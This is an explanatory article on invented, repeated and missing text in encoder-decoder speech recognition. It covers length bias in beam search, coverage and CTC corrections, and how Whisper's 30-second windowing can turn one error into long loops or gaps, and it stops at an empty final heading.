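# Invented, repeated and missing text in encoder-decoder speech recognition

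## How speech recognisers turn sound into text

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into written text, and is used for dictation, live captions and meeting transcripts. Many current speech recognisers combine two neural networks. The encoder turns the audio into a sequence of numerical vectors, and the decoder writes the transcript one token (a word, part of a word or sometimes a single character) at a time. The decoder has learned what written language usually looks like, which often lets it pick the right word when the sound is unclear. This also makes possible errors that a human typist would rarely make. The transcript may contain a fluent sentence that nobody said, repeat a phrase many times, or omit something the speaker plainly said.

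Researchers have published examples of invented, repeated and missing text. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) describe a speaker who says "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now". The transcript begins "will you let annabel ask her if she sees" and runs to 34 words about Annabel and an Aunt Rachel, none of them in the recording. Frieske and Shi had trained some of their recognisers on mismatched audio and text to provoke such errors. An example of repetition appears in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), where a speaker with an Indian accent reads "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers" and OpenAI's Whisper outputs "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". For missing speech, *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, includes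 a Swahili speaker who uses the English phrase "plaster work" three times. The transcript is fluent, grammatical Swahili but omits the phrase each time.

Only the loop looks wrong on the page. A reader without the recording would have no reason to doubt the other two.

### The encoder and the decoder

A recogniser receives sound as a list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 a second. The encoder works on short overlapping windows of this signal and produces one vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, for each window. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, which belongs to the same family of models that omitted "plaster work". Its encoder produces one vector every 20 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become 500 vectors. Later layers of the network mix information between the vectors, so each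 one also reflects the sound around its own window. The recogniser must then turn the 500 vectors into perhaps 25 words, without labels showing which vector belongs to which word.

An autoregressive decoder does this by writing. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, one token goes into the transcript, and the lengthened transcript becomes part of the input for the next step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens along the way gives the probability of the whole transcript y for the audio x:

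p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here yₜ is the token at position t. The vocabulary includes an end token, which marks the end of the transcript and whose probability is the last factor in the product. At every step, the decoder divides probability among all the tokens, treating the end token like any other.

A decoder can drop a word when ending the transcript early scores higher than continuing, as these made-up numbers show. Someone says "the cat sat", and the decoder gives "the" a probability of 0.9, "cat" 0.8, "sat" 0.9 and the end token 0.95, for a product of about 0.62. If the speaker mumbles the last word, the decoder might give "sat" only 0.3 after "the cat", and the end token 0.4. Stopping there scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.29, while adding "sat" and then ending scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.21. The transcript therefore reads "the cat" and looks complete.

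Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. The main alternative, beam search, keeps several partial transcripts and returns the one with the best score. In both methods, a transcript's score is the product of its token probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so each additional token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. This favours short transcripts, and engineers usually have to correct for it.

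Two other properties of the formula help explain these failures. First, every factor depends on the whole of the audio, x, and no term tracks how much of it has already been transcribed. A well-trained decoder mostly moves through the recording in order, but as Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, systems of this type may learn that order entirely from data, whereas older designs had it built in. Second, each token, right or wrong, affects the probabilities of all later ones. After "the 1st day of the 1st day of", the most likely continuation, judging by the text alone, is another "the 1st day of".

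### Two ways of connecting audio to text

The formula leaves open how the audio gets into each factor. In the older arrangement, which came to speech from machine translation, the decoder has dedicated layers for cross-attention. At step t these layers compare the decoder's current state with each audio vector hᵢ and compute a weight αₜ,ᵢ for it. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The decoder then receives the weighted average

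cₜ = Σᵢ αₜ,ᵢ hᵢ

and uses it in choosing the next token. When all goes well, the large weights sit on the stretch of audio where the next word is, and they slide forward as the text grows. If they settle in the wrong place, the decoder still gets an average of something, and still has to output a token. Whisper works this way, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe its decoder as an "audio-conditional language model", a phrase that fits the whole family.

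The newer arrangement has no separate mechanism for attending to the audio. It uses a large language model, a network that predicts the next token from all the preceding ones. The model's input is a sequence of vectors, one for each token, so engineers can put the audio vectors at the front of that sequence. The input in *Omnilingual ASR* consists of the audio vectors, a token that marks the beginning of the transcript, the transcript so far, and eventually the end token. The model's ordinary attention layers, which relate each position to the earlier ones, then cover both audio and text. If the encoder's vectors differ in size from those the language model takes, a small adapter network, or projector, converts them. Many systems also add a written instruction, such as a request to transcribe.

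Omnilingual ASR uses the design of a language model for its decoder. Most recognisers of the newer type, usually called LLM-based, reuse a pretrained language model, including what it has already learned.

Pretraining means training a network on one task, usually with far more data, before training it on its intended task. In speech recognition, the term covers two different things. Keren and colleagues pretrained their encoder on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. Stretches of the audio were masked, and the network learned to pick the correct representation for each gap from a set that also contained a hundred wrong ones. An encoder learns a lot about sounds this way, but its training includes no written text.

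Pretraining a language model uses only text. The model learns from an enormous body of writing to predict each token from the ones before it, p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which is the decoder's formula without x. Before engineers attach an encoder, the model therefore already assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a sentence without any audio. These probabilities are the language prior. Training on transcribed speech then adjusts the model so that the audio shifts them.

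A decoder trained from scratch also learns a prior, because it is trained to predict transcripts. Ginjala and colleagues call this an implicit language model, in contrast to the explicit one inside an LLM-based recogniser, and they sort recognisers by which of the two they contain, if either. The prior helps most when the sound is ambiguous, because the text so far can then decide between candidates. It is also a risk in these cases. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* that the prior can override the audio under difficult conditions. The output does not show whether a word came from the audio or the prior.

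### Labelling the audio frame by frame

A recogniser can work without an autoregressive decoder. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced CTC, a method that labels every encoder vector, or frame, and derives the transcript from the labels by a fixed rule. Each label is a character, a piece of a word, or a special blank that stands for no output. Keren and colleagues also built CTC versions of their recogniser, in which the entire text side is a single layer on top of the same kind of encoder.

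The rule has two steps: merge neighbouring labels that are identical, then delete the blanks. Hannun (2017), in the tutorial *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains it with the word "cat" and an input of six frames. Writing the blank as a dash, one possible labelling is

c c – a a t

Merging repeats gives c – a t, and deleting the blank gives "cat". A speaker who drags out the vowel produces more frames labelled "a", which merge into one. A double letter needs a blank between its two letters, or "hello" would come out as "helo".

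Now suppose the six frames contain silence. If the blank is the most probable label in each, the labelling is

– – – – – –

and the transcript is empty. An autoregressive decoder can also return an empty transcript, by choosing the end token straight away, but then the end token has to beat every plausible opening word in a single contest. In CTC no word is due. Noise can still produce a stray letter where it happens to resemble a consonant, so an empty output isn't guaranteed, and yet a fluent sentence would require a whole series of frames to go wrong in a coordinated way.

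Many labellings collapse to the same text. With six frames, 84 of them give "cat", among them – c a t – – and c a a a a t. The probability of a transcript is the sum over all of these frame paths:

p(y | x) = Σ_A ∏ₜ p(aₜ | x)

The sum runs over every path A that collapses to y, and aₜ is the label that the path assigns to frame t. The number of paths is very large for long recordings, but paths that have reached the same point in the text can share the rest of their calculation, which keeps training practical.

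Unlike the decoder's formula, CTC's formula conditions the factor for frame t only on the audio and not on earlier labels, so CTC predicts the frame labels independently of one another, given the audio. Hannun illustrates the drawback with a speaker who says "triple A", which can be correctly written as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter written is "A", the next should be another "A" and not the "r" of "triple", but the formula cannot express that link. CTC recognisers therefore learn much less than the decoder does about which words follow which. Many developers compensate by adding a separate language model when the system chooses its transcript, which brings a prior back in. The independence is also less complete than it sounds, because the encoder has usually processed the whole recording before any label comes out, and a frame's vector can carry some information about the words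 around it.

CTC also limits the transcript to at most one label per frame. With one frame every 20 milliseconds, ten seconds of audio produce no more than 500 labels. The autoregressive formula sets no length limit, so a decoder caught in a loop continues until it outputs the end token or reaches a preset maximum.

The transducer, which Prabhavalkar and colleagues present as an improvement on CTC, also moves through the audio vectors in order. At each vector it outputs zero or more tokens, then a blank that moves it to the next vector. Unlike CTC, it contains a small network that processes the text output so far, so every choice depends on the earlier tokens as well as the audio.

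### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its transcript with a correct reference text. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, describe the usual procedure. A program lines up the two texts with the fewest possible edits, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N words in the reference, the word error rate is

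WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the transcript reads "the cat sat on a", there is one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("mat"), so the WER is two errors in six words, or 33%. Deletions and substitutions together can never exceed the number of words spoken, but insertions have no limit, so the WER can exceed 100%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives an example in which a recogniser wrote "some of us" for the single word "summer's". Standard scoring counts this as one substitution and two insertions, which would be a WER of 300% if the word stood alone.

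The word error rate is a poor guide to the kind of error. The loop about the 1st day has twelve wrong words against ten spoken, so it scores 120%, which is lower than the score for the harmless "some of us". An empty transcript scores 100%, well below the 283% of the passage about Annabel. The three missing mentions of "plaster work" remove six of the utterance's 33 words, which alone would give 18%, but many small spelling mistakes could produce the same figure. Mansoor and colleagues make the same point with a dictation of eleven roughly equal sentences. The rate is about 9% whether the recogniser gets every eleventh word wrong or drops a full sentence and transcribes the other ten perfectly. For a recording without speech, N is zero and the rate is undefined, so researchers who study invented text in silence have to count it in some other way.

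### Names for the failures

A mishearing is an error in which the recogniser writes words that sound like what the speaker said. Frieske and Shi give the example of "millimeter roughly" transcribed as "miller made her roughly". A reader can guess the original words by reading the transcript aloud.

A hallucination is transcript text with no phonetic basis in the audio. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) used a similar definition for *HALAS*, a collection of hand-marked recogniser errors. Their annotators listened to each recording and marked any passage with "no phonetic correspondence" to it. Other researchers define hallucination by meaning. Frieske and Shi define it as fluent text semantically unrelated to what the speaker said, and *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) counts invented or contradictory information, including significant changes of meaning.

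The two tests mostly agree, and the Annabel passage fails both. They disagree on cases such as "grow sea monkeys" becoming "go and see what happens", which Ginjala and colleagues class as a hallucination because the meaning has changed completely. Judged by sound, "go and see" is a fair mishearing of "grow sea", and only "what happens" has little basis in the audio. Hallucination rates are therefore not directly comparable between studies that define hallucination differently, even when the recogniser is the same.

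In a repetition loop, a word or phrase appears over and over in the transcript, more often than the speaker said it. Repetition alone is not enough, because people stammer and say things like "no, no, no". Some loops start from real speech. Frieske and Shi, for example, show "indeed ah" transcribed as "indeed" surrounded by a long run of "ay". Others repeat something the speaker never said, such as "the 1st day of". Barański and colleagues had annotators label the two kinds separately, but count both as hallucination. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* does not count meaningless repetition as hallucination.

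Truncation is the loss of spoken content because the decoder stops early or skips ahead. Researchers set different thresholds for it. Mansoor and colleagues count five or more consecutive missing words as a missing stretch, and the loss of the last three or more words as a cut-off ending. They note that a cut-off ending leaves no visible gap in the text. Kuang and colleagues use "catastrophic deletion" only for outputs that lack most of what the speaker said. Under either definition, the Swahili sentence would have only ordinary omissions of two words each, even though the decoder skipped the same phrase every time it occurred.

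Words can go missing before the audio reaches the encoder. Many products first run voice activity detection (VAD), a separate step that finds the stretches of audio containing speech, and some discard everything else. If the detector classifies whispered words as silence, these products remove them before encoding, and the transcript looks the same as if the decoder had skipped them.

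## Early attention-based recognisers on long utterances

An attention-based decoder weighs a few dozen source words in machine translation, but in speech recognition it has to weigh hundreds or thousands of audio vectors, many of them nearly alike. The first recognisers of this kind appeared around 2015. For the next few years, their developers repeatedly found that a recogniser that did well on clips of a few seconds could skip or repeat speech in much longer ones.

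*Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) contains an early hint of the problem. Its recogniser, which writes one character at a time, trained slowly when the attention had to search the encoder's full output, and after a month its results were still worse than the final version's. The developers then had the encoder merge neighbouring vectors in three stages, which left an eighth as many to search.

### Losing the place in the recording

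In *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition*, Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2015) trained a translation model on TIMIT, a small collection of English sentences, most under five seconds long. The recogniser output phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, so its score was a phoneme error rate, which works like the word error rate.

The model used content-based attention, so the weights depended only on how well each audio vector matched the decoder's state, not on the vector's position in the recording. This should have made it hard to tell apart two occurrences of the same sound, but the model handled repeated sounds within a sentence and reached an error rate of 18.7%, against 17.7% for a transducer.

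To see how their model handled long recordings, Chorowski and colleagues joined up to 15 utterances, either copies of one or a random selection. They forced the decoder to output the correct phonemes and checked where the attention weights fell. On recordings that were too long for it, the model aligned about 40 phonemes correctly, jumped to the end, and cycled over the last ten phonemes. They concluded that the model had learned to track its approximate position in the recording, but only up to the lengths in its training data.

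Their remedy, location-aware attention, gives the network its own previous weights as an extra input. The network computes a score eₜ,ᵢ for each audio vector hᵢ at step t and turns the scores into the weights αₜ,ᵢ:

eₜ,ᵢ = wᵀ tanh(W sₜ₋₁ + V hᵢ + U fₜ,ᵢ + b)

Here sₜ₋₁ is the decoder's state, and w, W, V, U and b are learned. Without the term U fₜ,ᵢ, this is content-based attention. The vector fₜ,ᵢ summarises the previous step's weights near position i, using ten learned filters. The network can therefore learn to favour positions just after the last one it used, though a strong enough match elsewhere can still receive more weight.

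Adding location awareness to the attention made little difference on single utterances, where the error rate was 18.0%. It helped much more on joined recordings, especially when Chorowski and colleagues also restricted the attention to a window around its previous position. The location-aware recogniser then kept an error rate of about 20% on recordings made from as many as 11 utterances. The content-based model still failed on joined recordings with the window. When the phrase "Michael colored" occurred seven times in a row, that model confused the repetitions from the third one on.

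### Why the decoder can stop early or go back

The decoder's formula does not track which audio it has already transcribed, so nothing forces the attention to move forward or to cover the whole recording before the end token. *Hybrid CTC/Attention Architecture for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Watanabe, Hori and colleagues, 2017) points out that this freedom suits translation, where word order differs between languages. Speech and its transcript run in the same order, apart from small deviations such as "iron", in which the "r" and the "o" swap places. With this freedom, a speech decoder may output the end token with audio left over, or attend to the same stretch again and repeat the words.

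Training does not remove the problem. Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, note that during training the decoder always receives the correct text so far and is scored only on the next character. This does not ensure that it transcribes the whole recording. In use, the decoder continues from its own text, and one mistake may make it skip some words and resume elsewhere in the recording.

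### Length bias in search

Chorowski and Jaitly trained a location-aware recogniser on the Wall Street Journal corpus, in which speakers read newspaper text aloud. In one recording the speaker begins "chase is nigeria's registrar" and then describes a society as "an independent organization hired to count votes". The recogniser gave the complete, correct transcript a log probability of −34.5. It gave higher scores to a transcript that stopped after "registrar" (−31.2) and one that left out the opening (−19.9). An empty transcript scored highest, at −12.5.

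Search programs usually work with the logarithms of probabilities, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and smaller probabilities have negative logarithms, so the score closest to zero is best.

A longer made-up example than "the cat sat" shows that a short transcript can win even when its end token is very improbable. A speaker says 20 words, each of them one token. The decoder gives each of the first five words a probability of 0.9. It then gives the end token only 0.01, as it should, because the speaker is still talking. The remaining 15 words are harder to make out and get 0.7 each, and the end token after them gets 0.9. The two transcripts score

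5 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.01 = −5.13

5 × ln 0.9 + 15 × ln 0.7 + ln 0.9 = −5.98

One very improbable token costs less than 15 fairly probable ones, so the truncated transcript wins.

Greedy decoding would not make this mistake, because at the sixth step it would choose the word at 0.7 over the end token at 0.01. Beam search can make it if the beam is wide enough to keep the finished five-word candidate for the final comparison. A more thorough search can therefore give worse transcripts. Zhou, Schlüter and Ney (2020), in *Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias*, measured this on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. When they widened the beam from 64 candidates to 5,000 on the harder of two development sets, the word error rate rose from 11.1% to 32.0%. Deleted words rose from about 1,300 to 13,500, and the average transcript shrank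 to 13.2 words, compared with the 17.8 spoken.

This preference for short transcripts is called length bias. The usual correction, length normalisation, divides each score by the number of tokens, including the end token. In the example, this ranks the full transcript above the short one, but it also makes a third candidate competitive. Suppose the decoder writes all 20 words and then loops for 30 more tokens. Each repetition makes the next one easy to predict, so each looped token gets a probability of 0.99.

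| Transcript | Tokens | Score | Score divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five words only | 6 | −5.13 | −0.86 |
| All 20 words | 21 | −5.98 | −0.28 |
| All 20 words and a 30-token loop | 51 | −6.28 | −0.12 |

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens moves the looped hypothesis from the worst score of the three to the best. Each looped token barely lowers the total but raises the count by one, which improves the average. The division is meant to prevent truncation, but it therefore also favours loops.

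Zhou and colleagues found a real utterance, "glorious london", that their recogniser transcribed correctly with a beam of 64. With a beam of 5,000, it output "zarathustra" followed by "de l'oiseau" four times. The correct words originally scored −10.55 and the loop −111.39, but dividing by length changed these scores to −3.52 and −3.28, so the recogniser chose the loop. Their baseline, which combined length normalisation with a limit on when the end token may appear, worked well at ordinary beam sizes, with 7.5% errors at 64. At 5,000, the error rate was 15.7%, and inserted words had risen from about 600 to 4,600.

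Another correction adds a fixed reward for every token. In the example, each looped token worsens the total by 0.01, so with any reward above 0.01, every further repetition improves it, without limit. *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2015) reports that with a large reward, the search could keep improving its score by looping over the recording, because the decoder's own penalty for jumping back was too small. The developers stopped the looping by narrowing the attention window on the side of the audio already used.

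Zhou and colleagues replaced both corrections with an estimate of the transcript's length. They take the probability that the transcript ends at a given step to be the share of the beam's total probability that belongs to candidates ending there. A candidate's final score is its own share of the beam at its last step, multiplied by the probability that the transcript did not end at any earlier step. This lowers the score of a long loop for every earlier step at which the transcript could plausibly have ended. The error rate was 7.2% with both 64 and 5,000 candidates. However, the method relies on the search discarding weak candidates. With an unlimited beam, the score becomes the original product again, and the bias can return.

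### Coverage terms

None of these corrections takes account of which parts of the audio the decoder has used. Chorowski and Jaitly proposed a coverage term that does:

coverage = Σᵢ [ Σₜ αₜ,ᵢ > τ ]

The inner sum is the total attention that audio vector i has received from all tokens so far. The bracket equals 1 if that total exceeds a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise, so the term counts the vectors the decoder has used. The search adds this count, multiplied by a weight, to each candidate's score.

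In the made-up example, the five-word transcript would get no points for the audio of the 15 words it leaves out. The 30 looped tokens would add no points, because the audio they return to has already been counted. With a suitable weight, the full transcript would rank first.

Chorowski and Jaitly compared the coverage term with two alternatives, in searches that also used a separate language model. One barred the end token unless its probability was close to that of the most probable token. This prevented early endings but not omissions at the start or in the middle, and it was not enough with wide beams. The other rewarded length, which improved results but inserted more words than the coverage term and had a higher error rate overall. The length reward did not cause loops in their tests, which they suspected was due to label smoothing, a training method that reserves some probability for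 characters other than the correct one. With label smoothing, the coverage term and the language model, the word error rate on the test set was 6.7%, compared with 8.9% without label smoothing.

*An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model* (2017) uses a version of this idea that penalises audio with too little attention. It describes this version as less prone to "babbling" than a length reward, since extra tokens that attend to the same audio do not improve the score. But a loop may still lower the score very little, so *Espresso* (2019), a speech recognition toolkit, sets a second, higher threshold and lowers the score when attention exceeds it. On the Wall Street Journal recordings, this reduced both deletions and repeated phrases.

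### Scoring with CTC and attention together

Watanabe and colleagues considered these terms hard to tune because settings that suited one set of recordings might not suit another. They also noted that the coverage term has no explicit way to block an early end token. The term only adds to the score, so a sufficiently probable end token can outweigh it.

Their alternative was to attach a CTC layer to the encoder, next to the attention decoder, and train the two together. During beam search, both score every candidate y:

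score(y) = λ log p_CTC(y | x) + (1 − λ) log p_att(y | x)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The CTC probability adds a constraint that the decoder lacks, because every labelling it sums over accounts for each frame once, in order. Suppose that each of the 15 omitted words in the made-up example contains one frame in which the CTC layer gives the blank a probability of only 0.01. A labelling that leaves the words out has to put blanks in those frames, which lowers its log probability by 15 × 4.61, or about 69. With λ at 0.1, this lowers the score of the truncated transcript by 6.9, when it had led by only 0.85. A loop is just as hard to fit in, because each looped token needs a frame in which it is plausible, and the words actually spoken already occupy the speech frames.

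The decoder extends a transcript token by token, while CTC moves through the audio frame by frame, so their scores are hard to combine during the search. Watanabe and colleagues tried two solutions. The first runs the beam search with the decoder alone, then rescores the completed candidates with CTC. The second also scores unfinished candidates, by adding up the CTC probabilities of every transcript that begins with the text so far. This lets the search drop badly aligned candidates early, and it was faster and slightly more accurate than the first.

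They tested the design on Japanese and Mandarin and measured character error rate, since neither language puts spaces between words. With 581 hours of Japanese lectures and presentations for training, attention alone had error rates of 11.4%, 7.9% and 9.0% on three test sets. Joint training with CTC lowered these to 10.5%, 7.6% and 8.3%, and also using CTC in the search (joint scoring) lowered them to 10.0%, 7.1% and 7.6%. On Mandarin telephone calls, attention alone had an error rate of 37.8%, and joint training lowered it to 36.6%. Adding a coverage term to joint training gave 35.3%, and replacing that term with joint scoring gave 33.9%. Using both the coverage term and joint scoring gave a slightly worse 34.2%.

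The joint search needed no length reward and no minimum or maximum length, although Watanabe and colleagues still chose a different λ for each language. The gains are only indirect evidence about truncation and loops, because the character error rate counts them together with mishearings. The system had to process a whole recording before it could write the first character, which ruled out live captions.

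### From seconds to minutes

A lecture is a harder test than single sentences or joined clips. In *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition*, Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained several designs at Google on 125,000 hours of YouTube speech, in clips of at most about 17 seconds. They tested them on 296 videos of two to nine minutes, which they first cut only at silences, leaving pieces of up to a few minutes.

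Standard attention had a word error rate of 67.1%. Deletions accounted for 63.2 points and insertions for only 0.7, so the recogniser transcribed part of each long piece and omitted the rest. The weakness seen in the 2015 alignment test appeared here as missing text, probably because the decoder could stop. In the earlier test it had to keep producing output, and its attention looped.

Chiu and colleagues also tried several kinds of monotonic attention, which can only move forward. In the simplest, the network scans the audio vectors from its last position and selects one. Another also lets the decoder look back over all the vectors before the selected one. A third spreads the weights in bell-shaped curves whose centres can only move forward. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

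| Design | Cut at silences only | Pieces of up to 16 seconds | Overlapping 8-second windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 67.1 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Monotonic, one vector | 55.6 | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| Monotonic, with full look-back | 49.4 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Monotonic, bell curves | 18.8 | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| Transducer | 12.0 | 13.2 | 12.3 |

Moving forward through the audio was not enough by itself, which makes sense if the decoder can still output the end token before the audio ends. The transducer, which has to pass every vector before it can finish, did best on the long pieces.

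In the last column, each window overlaps the next by half, so the recogniser transcribes every word twice. A program aligns the two versions and, where they differ, keeps the word further from the edge of its window, because the recogniser had more context there. This doubles the computation, but it made the attention models as good as the transducer. It worked by giving the decoder clips as short as those in its training data, and did not change how the decoder behaves on long audio. Whisper later used 30-second windows too, and still skips speech in long recordings.

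### Position cues in recent recognisers

The problem persists in newer networks. Swietojanski, Li and colleagues at Apple studied it in *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings* (2025). In the cross-attention of current recognisers, shuffling the audio vectors would not change the result unless the vectors themselves contain information about their order. Decoders trained on separate clips find that information at the edges, where the first vectors have no audio before them and the last have none after them. The decoder learns to use the resulting patterns as landmarks.

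The landmarks disappear when an encoder processes a long recording continuously and the decoder receives a segment from the middle. On recordings of TED talks, this raised the word error rate of one recogniser from 5.1% to 295%. The decoder rarely output the end token, and transcribed the same stretch repeatedly until the output reached its maximum length. With joint CTC and attention scoring, the rate rose only from 4.9% to 14.5%.

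Swietojanski and colleagues trained on segments encoded along with the surrounding audio, which removed the landmarks. In the cross-attention, they also gave each vector a code for its position in the segment. With only the position code, the error rate was still 145%, probably because the landmarks in ordinary clips were easier to learn from. With only the extra audio, it was 40.3%. With both changes, it fell to 5.0%, about the same as for separately encoded segments, and joint scoring lowered it to 4.5%. According to Apple's researchers, the work has improved products including live captions and voicemail transcription.

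CTC can also steer the attention directly. *Improving Cross-Attention based on Positional Alignment during Inference* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the CTC score of a partial transcript to estimate which part of the audio the text has reached. During decoding, it multiplies the cross-attention by a bell-shaped mask centred there, which suppresses attention to distant audio. The CTC estimate comes from a separate part of the network, whereas the 2015 window was centred on the attention's own last position and could follow the attention to the wrong place. Some LLM-based recognisers instead use CTC to give the language model a draft transcript.

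On LibriSpeech recordings longer than 20 seconds, the mask cut the error rate from 26.41% to 3.06%. Oh and colleagues made these recordings by joining three utterances, much as Chorowski's group had done ten years earlier, so the result may not hold for an hour of continuous conversation.

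## Whisper on hour-long recordings

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, also transcribes long recordings in short pieces, but the position of each piece depends on the decoder's output for the previous one. The decoder outputs time codes along with the words. The program around it uses the last time code to place the next 30-second window and gives the decoder the text it has already produced, so one mistake can affect many windows.

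Newer recognisers are more accurate in the languages they cover, but Whisper is still the most widely used open one. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper large-v3, eight times as many as for the next most downloaded open recogniser.

### Training on web transcripts

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and its accompanying transcripts. Of these, 117,000 hours paired non-English speech with transcripts in the same language, and another 125,000 paired it with English translations.

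Because web transcripts vary in quality, Radford and colleagues filtered out transcripts produced by other speech recognisers and pairs in which the speech and the text were in different languages. After training a first model, they inspected the sources with the highest error rates and found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or did not line up with it. They removed these too, since such pairs teach a decoder to invent or omit words. During development, Whisper also tended to guess speakers' names, because many web transcripts include them but they can rarely be inferred from 30 seconds of audio. Brief further training on transcripts without names stopped this.

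The encoder turns each 30-second window into 1,500 vectors. The original models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. OpenAI later released large-v2, large-v3 and large-v3-turbo, a faster version of large-v3 with four decoder layers instead of 32.

Each transcript begins with special tokens that give the language, the task (transcription or translation into English) and whether the decoder should write time codes. With time codes on, the decoder writes each caption's start time, then its words, then its end time, with both times measured from the beginning of the window. Radford and colleagues trained the decoder to output a no-speech token for windows without speech. In some training examples, they also put the preceding part of the transcript before the special tokens, hoping the decoder would learn to use it when the audio was ambiguous.

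### How the window moves

Suppose the first window covers 0:00 to 0:30. The decoder writes one caption from 0.0 to 8.4 seconds and another from 8.4 to 26.4. A third sentence starts at 26.4 seconds and continues past the end of the window, so the decoder writes only its start time. The program keeps the two complete captions and starts the next window at 26.4 seconds, so that it includes the whole third sentence. If a window's transcript instead ends with a caption's end time, the program treats the rest of the window as containing no speech and moves on by the full 30 seconds.

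This rule can turn a small decoding error into a long gap. If the decoder transcribes the first 12 seconds, writes the end time 12.0 and then outputs the end token while the speaker is still talking, the program moves to 0:30 and the transcript misses 18 seconds of speech. A wrong time code can also cause a gap. If a caption ends at 18 seconds but the decoder gives 27 as both its end and the start of the next caption, the next window starts at 0:27 and nine seconds are lost. Both transcripts read smoothly and show no sign of the gap.

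If Whisper predicts a timestamp that is too early, it transcribes the same speech twice. In 2023 OpenAI fixed a bug in which wrongly predicted timestamps sent the program into an infinite loop.

Radford and colleagues also found that Whisper sometimes ignored the first few words of a window, so they required the first caption to start within the window's first second. The average word error rate across seven sets of long recordings stayed at 10.0%. The rate fell from 6.16% to 5.26% on clips from a late-night television show and rose from 11.0% to 11.5% on a set of podcasts.

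### A loop across three windows

The program passes up to 224 tokens of earlier text to the decoder with each new window. This is meant to keep names, spelling and punctuation consistent, but it also passes on errors. *Whisper-CD* (Ahn, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows an interview in which the interviewer says "So tell me a little bit about growing up in Atlanta". Whisper wrote "So tell me a little bit" 16 times, and the rest of the question and the answer are missing from the excerpt. The timings and token counts below are invented but follow the program's rules, with the retries described later switched off.

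In the first window, from 0:00 to 0:30, the loop starts at 0:20. The decoder writes 16 copies of the phrase without another time code, then stops. With no time code to continue from, the program moves to 0:30. The ten seconds of speech after 0:20 are missing from the transcript.

In the second window, from 0:30 to 1:00, the man is answering, and his first word is "well". The 16 copies, at six tokens each, take up 96 of the 224 tokens of earlier text. The audio supports "well" as the next word, but the earlier text supports "so". If the decoder follows the text, it resumes the loop with "so", the phrase's first token, and this time fills the whole window's output with the phrase.

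By the third window, from 1:00 to 1:30, the earlier text contains only 37 copies of the phrase. The conversation has dropped out of the 224 tokens, so nothing in the text favours any other continuation. The loop continues until some speech is clear enough to break it or the recording ends.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, ran Whisper on a 30-minute news broadcast from Congo. Its *A Deep Dive Exploration Applying OpenAI's Whisper ASR* reports that one run with the small model repeated itself for five full minutes, the length of ten windows.

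Ahn and colleagues ran large-v3 with and without the earlier text, using greedy decoding. On CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, the earlier text raised the word error rate by more than 190 percentage points, to 209%. On Earnings-22, a collection of company earnings calls, it raised the rate by more than 500 points, to 521%. The rates without it must therefore have been below about 19% and 21%.

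With OpenAI's default settings, the earlier text does far less harm. *Context-Aware Interleaved Batching for WhisperX* (Bain and Bain, 2026) tested large-v2 on 15 earnings calls from a related collection, Earnings-21. The word error rate was 12.0% with earlier text and 11.9% without it. As intended, the earlier text raised the share of names and technical terms transcribed correctly, from 66.9% to 72.0%.

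Bain and Bain blame much of the remaining harm on wrong time codes. They tested this with WhisperX, which ignores Whisper's time codes and uses voice activity detection to cut the recording at silences. With these cuts, the error rate was 8.4% without earlier text and 8.2% with it, so the earlier text no longer made the transcript worse. Cutting at silences lowered the error rate by more than three points in both cases.

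Whisper's training examples contain the correct earlier text, so the mismatch between training and use that Chorowski and Jaitly described within a single transcript may also contribute. *Joint ASR and Speaker Role Tagging with Serialized Output Training* (2025) suggests that this mismatch explains why a Whisper model fine-tuned to label who is speaking performed worse when trained with earlier text than without it.

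If a model transcribes each piece of audio without the text of earlier pieces as input, a loop can ruin only one piece. *Murmur* (2026) shows this with VibeVoice-ASR, a newer recogniser that can process long recordings in a single pass. On each of four collections of recordings, loops ruined the whole transcript in between 2% and 19% of single-pass runs. When the same model transcribed the pieces separately, a loop ruined only one piece.

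### Why a loop sustains itself

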